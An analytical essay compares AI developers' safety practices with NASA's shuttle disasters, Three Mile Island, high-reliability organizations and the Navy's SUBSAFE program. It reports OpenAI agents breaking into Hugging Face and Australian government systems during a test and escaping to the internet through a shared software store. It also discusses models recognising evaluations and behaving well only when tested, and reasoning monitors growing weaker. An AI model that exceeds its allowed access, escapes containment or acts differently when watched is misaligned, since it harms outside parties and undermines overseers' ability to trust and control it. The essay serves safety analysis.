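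NASA had to decide whether to launch before ignition. An AI developer can try a model on a few users and withdraw it if something goes wrong, so an early mistake need not be final. But when work is gradual, there is no equivalent of the night before a launch, when anyone with a doubt knows to raise it. Stopping can also be slow. In one OpenAI incident after the Hugging Face break-in, monitoring raised an alarm but did not shut the model down, and someone ended the training run by hand two and a half hours later, according to 华尔街见闻's *OpenAI「12朝元老」辞职死谏*.

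Unlike the shuttle's seals, AI models can sometimes tell when they are being tested. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham, Edkins and colleagues asked models to judge whether transcripts came from tests or real use. Given one of each, Gemini 2.5 Pro would correctly pick out the test about 83 percent of the time, and the human judges about 92 percent. Developers have since replaced the models in that experiment. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports until he resigned, warns in The Straits Times' *Ex-OpenAI engineer says AI needs layers of safety, like nuclear plants* that models are getting better at detecting tests.

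A model that recognizes a test may not act on that knowledge, but if it does, the results can mislead badly. A model that misbehaves in 5 percent of real tasks, but recognizes four tests in five and behaves well in those, will misbehave in only 1 percent of tests. Researchers can look for signs of this in the model's written reasoning. But OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said in Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover* that this monitoring may become less effective as models do more of their computation without writing it out.

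Each new model has no safety record of its own, which ought to prompt a new review. But anomalies recur far more often than models change. OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly investigating tens of thousands of incidents, while a NASA reviewer saw 24 flights in nearly five years. An engineer who reviews agents' activity could therefore get used to odd behavior much faster. That many incidents would also let a company track how often its staff dismiss alerts and notice any change in that rate.

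OpenAI needed about a day to replace the flattering version of GPT-4o, while NASA took 32 months to redesign the booster joint and fly again. Most faults are therefore easier to correct in software. But a developer cannot undo a death, or recall a model's weights once it has published them or a thief has copied them.

The astronauts knew spaceflight was dangerous, although nobody had told them about the O-rings. Hugging Face and the Australian government, by contrast, had no say in the OpenAI agents that broke into their systems. People who decide on a risk have less reason to be careful when strangers bear it, though lawsuits may make the company that took the risk pay for some of the harm.

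### Leaders who warn of catastrophe

NASA management put the risk of losing a shuttle at 1 in 100,000. In September 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, put the chance that AI would turn out "really, really badly" at 25 percent. The figures aren't directly comparable, because NASA's concerns a single flight and Amodei's concerns the future of a technology. Still, NASA's managers did not talk about the shuttle the way Amodei talks about AI. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he calls it "deeply unclear" whether society is mature enough for the power it is about to receive. He and Sam Altman signed the 2023 statement, quoted in Dispatches' *AI and Its Discontents*, that ranks the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

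Barkett and colleagues accept that people in AI are far more aware of the risks than people at NASA or Boeing were. They argue that awareness does not prevent normalization while the same organizational pressures remain, but admit that this is easier to assert than to verify. They also note that warning about AI is part of some developers' commercial identity, so a public warning is uncertain evidence of how worried its author is.

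Someone can believe that AI might end civilization and still think a particular alert is nothing unusual. OpenAI's leaders had warned of catastrophe for years, but on June 27, 2026, its on-call staff advised letting a test continue. General awareness of the danger therefore makes normalization somewhat less likely at best, because it doesn't set a limit for any specific anomaly.

The larger decision to keep building more powerful models is better explained by open acceptance of risk than by normalization, since the people making it say the danger is real. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sam Altman tells Politico the world "should accept some harm from AI"*, reports Altman's view that the benefits justify some harm. As in amoral calculation, the decision-makers know of the danger and may gain from accepting it. 凤凰网's *奥特曼称AI安全与发展难两全* (2026) puts Brockman's stake in OpenAI at $30 billion or more, although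 Altman holds no shares. But the decision-makers defend their choice in public, so others can dispute it.

A risk that people accept openly can still grow without anyone noticing. "Some harm" sets no measurable limit, so nobody can say when the world has accepted enough. OpenAI was more specific on November 30. The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* reports that the company would rather never build superintelligence than give up humanity's control over its future. OpenAI proposed basing capability thresholds partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and letting developers pass the first threshold mainly if they can still monitor their models. If developers agreed on such limits in advance, outsiders could at least see when someone changed them.

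### Learning through release

In what it calls iterative deployment, OpenAI releases a model, studies how people use it and improves the safeguards for the next one. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* explains that the company once expected artificial general intelligence, or AGI, to arrive in a sudden jump, so the best it could do was practice by treating weaker systems with outsized caution. It now expects a series of steadily more useful systems and thinks it can learn from each one how to make the next one safe. On this view, "deployment aids rather than opposes safety." Altman defended the approach again in November 2026, arguing that contact with reality is the only known way to make AI safe.

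OpenAI describes its initial decision to withhold GPT-2, a 2019 model, as part of an older, more cautious approach. Miles Brundage, who worked on that release, disagrees. According to Fortune, he argued that OpenAI had released GPT-2 in stages and shared lessons at each stage, which was already iterative deployment. If he is right, a developer can learn from releasing a model and still be quite cautious.

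Robinson argued in *I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken* (The Atlantic, October 3, 2026) that OpenAI's approach of iterative deployment "guarantees periodic failures," and that the failures grow as models become more powerful. People Matters quotes his view that AI laboratories should run like "nuclear power plants or busy airports," with layers of redundancy. Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’* reports that he also wants new science that can show whether models will make safe choices when nobody is watching, and that he wants it before companies build much more capable ones.

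OpenAI replied that it does not let its models become more capable than it can safely manage, and that it pauses training or holds models back when necessary, as it had just done with GPT-6.1 Astra. Brockman said in TheWrap's *Sam Altman Says He Doesn't Know if Anthropic's AI Development Is Safe* that the company had moved a quarter of its production engineers to security work around August.

Both sides say they want redundancy. OpenAI had already claimed to layer its defenses, as the aerospace and nuclear industries do, so that an incident could happen only if every layer failed. The events of July support Robinson's view that the layers were too thin. Agents found a new way onto the internet within about a day of the restart, and OpenAI learned of the Hugging Face break-in only after it had happened.

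The disagreement is mainly about whether a company can safely learn from its failures. If each lesson halves the chance of failure in the next model, but a failure of that model would do ten times as much damage, the expected damage still rises fivefold with each generation. According to Tom's Hardware, Robinson thinks an irreversible loss of control would be much worse than any meltdown, and nobody could use the lessons from it. OpenAI's argument is much stronger for failures like the flattering GPT-4o, which the company could see and reverse.

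OpenAI's argument is also about releases, but its agents broke into Hugging Face during a test of a model the company never intended to release. Staff could have learned most of what they learned from the break-in by running the test inside a properly closed network.

Robinson's proposal is also hard to apply when a developer doesn't know how its model might fail, because it can't be sure which safeguards to duplicate. Airlines and nuclear operators know fairly well how an engine or a pump can fail, and they learned many of their safety rules from accidents. Robinson's call for new science partly addresses this gap in knowledge, but that science could take a very long time.

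Barkett and colleagues suggest a middle course, in which developers release models in stages but need new evidence of safety before each stage. If developers instead move to the next stage by default and need proof of failure to stop, they reverse the burden of proof as NASA did.

### Three Mile Island and normal accidents

The best-known American nuclear accident happened at a plant with many backup systems. Early on March 28, 1979, pumps stopped supplying water to Unit 2 at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Pressure rose in the reactor, and a relief valve opened as designed but then stuck open. Operators thought it had closed because an indicator light had gone out, but that meant only that the control system had signaled the valve to close. Based on another instrument's reading, the reactor seemed to have too much water, so the operators cut back the emergency cooling. But the reactor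 was losing water through the valve, and about half of its core melted.

Charles Perrow built his theory of normal accidents around cases like this. He thought accidents were unavoidable in systems with two properties. The first is interactive complexity, which means that parts affect one another in ways people do not expect and may not be able to see. The second is tight coupling, which means that trouble spreads before anyone has time to work out what is happening. Extra safety devices may not help, because each one adds new ways for the parts to interact.

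Not everyone agrees that the Three Mile Island accident was unavoidable. In September 1977, a similar valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. Operators there also cut back the cooling, but the reactor was running at low power and suffered little harm. An engineer at the manufacturer warned colleagues that a repeat could be serious, but nobody passed the warning to the operators at Three Mile Island. Barkett and colleagues add that operators had become used to handling small anomalies with informal workarounds. On this evidence, the accident also resulted from a failure to learn from a near miss, and better management could have prevented that failure.

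### High-reliability organizations

In the 1980s a group at the University of California, Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, studied organizations that did dangerous work with remarkably few accidents, such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control centers. These high-reliability organizations train constantly, treat small failures as warnings and let the people who know most make urgent decisions, whatever their rank. On the carrier *Carl Vinson*, a sailor reported that he had lost a tool on the flight deck, where a jet engine could have sucked it in. Officers diverted airborne planes to bases on land until the crew found the tool, and they commended the sailor at a ceremony the next day.

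The Berkeley group chose organizations with good records, so its work can't show how many others did the same things and still had accidents. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), Scott Sagan tested both theories on American nuclear weapons, which had never detonated by accident. He found so many close calls that he considered Perrow's theory the better guide.

Perrow's two properties give a rough idea of which theory suits which AI activity.

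| Activity | Unexpected interactions | Speed of trouble | Better fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running many agents in shared systems | Common | Fast | Normal accidents |
| Pretraining a new model | Common | Usually slow | Neither, since there is time to stop but little repetition |
| Protecting weights, answering alerts, and releasing or withdrawing updates | Fewer | Fast | High reliability |

OpenAI's shared software store, which agents turned into a message board and a route to the internet, is a good example of an unexpected interaction. But people had seen earlier signs of trouble, as they had at Three Mile Island, so Perrow's theory doesn't show that the break-in was inevitable. Answering alerts is more like work on a flight deck, because staff do it every day and can practice. A developer could copy the *Carl Vinson* by praising an engineer who stops an expensive run over what turns out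 to be a false alarm.

### What SUBSAFE has that AI developers lack

The US Navy has kept one safety standard for more than 60 years. After the submarine *Thresher* sank in April 1963 with 129 people aboard, the Navy created SUBSAFE, a program that certifies the parts that keep water out of a submarine and let it surface if water gets in. *Reflections on safety*, a post on the OECD's AI website by a former spacecraft test engineer, reports that the Navy has never lost a SUBSAFE-certified submarine. Between 1915 and 1963, it lost 16 submarines outside combat, or about one every three years. Better designs and materials probably explain some of the improvement.

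The submarine *Scorpion*, lost in 1968, had not been certified under SUBSAFE. The post blames the loss on schedule pressure that left it uncertified, but Rear Admiral Paul Sullivan told Congress in 2003 that, based on the evidence, SUBSAFE would not have prevented it.

SUBSAFE requires documentary evidence for each certified part, such as an inspection record for a weld. A separate authority sets the technical requirements, so the manager responsible for a submarine's budget and schedule cannot waive them alone. A third group audits the work. Staff study the loss of *Thresher* every year. The board that investigated *Columbia* found that the Navy rarely granted waivers under SUBSAFE, while NASA had granted thousands.

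AI developers lack several conditions that make this possible:

- **A narrow hazard:** SUBSAFE covers flooding, and engineers can calculate the pressure a hull must withstand. "Misalignment" covers many kinds of behavior, most with no agreed limit.
- **Evidence that lasts:** A sound weld changes slowly, and it behaves the same whether or not an inspector is present. Further training can change a model within days.
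- **Separate authority:** OpenAI's leadership appoints its Safety Advisory Group and can decide without it.
- **A customer who will wait:** The Navy does not lose buyers if a submarine is late. Altman describes AI development as a "race dynamic in the fog of war," in which companies do not know one another's safety practices.
- **Relevant experience:** Robinson wrote that in three and a half years at OpenAI he had never, to his knowledge, met a colleague with hands-on experience of keeping aircraft flying safely or reactors from melting down.

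Developers could still use the method for one part of their work, closed test networks. Like a hull, such a network is either sealed or not. Before each run, someone outside the research team could check every connection, record the results and block the run if any record was missing. The network would also need checking during the run, since agents may look for a way out.
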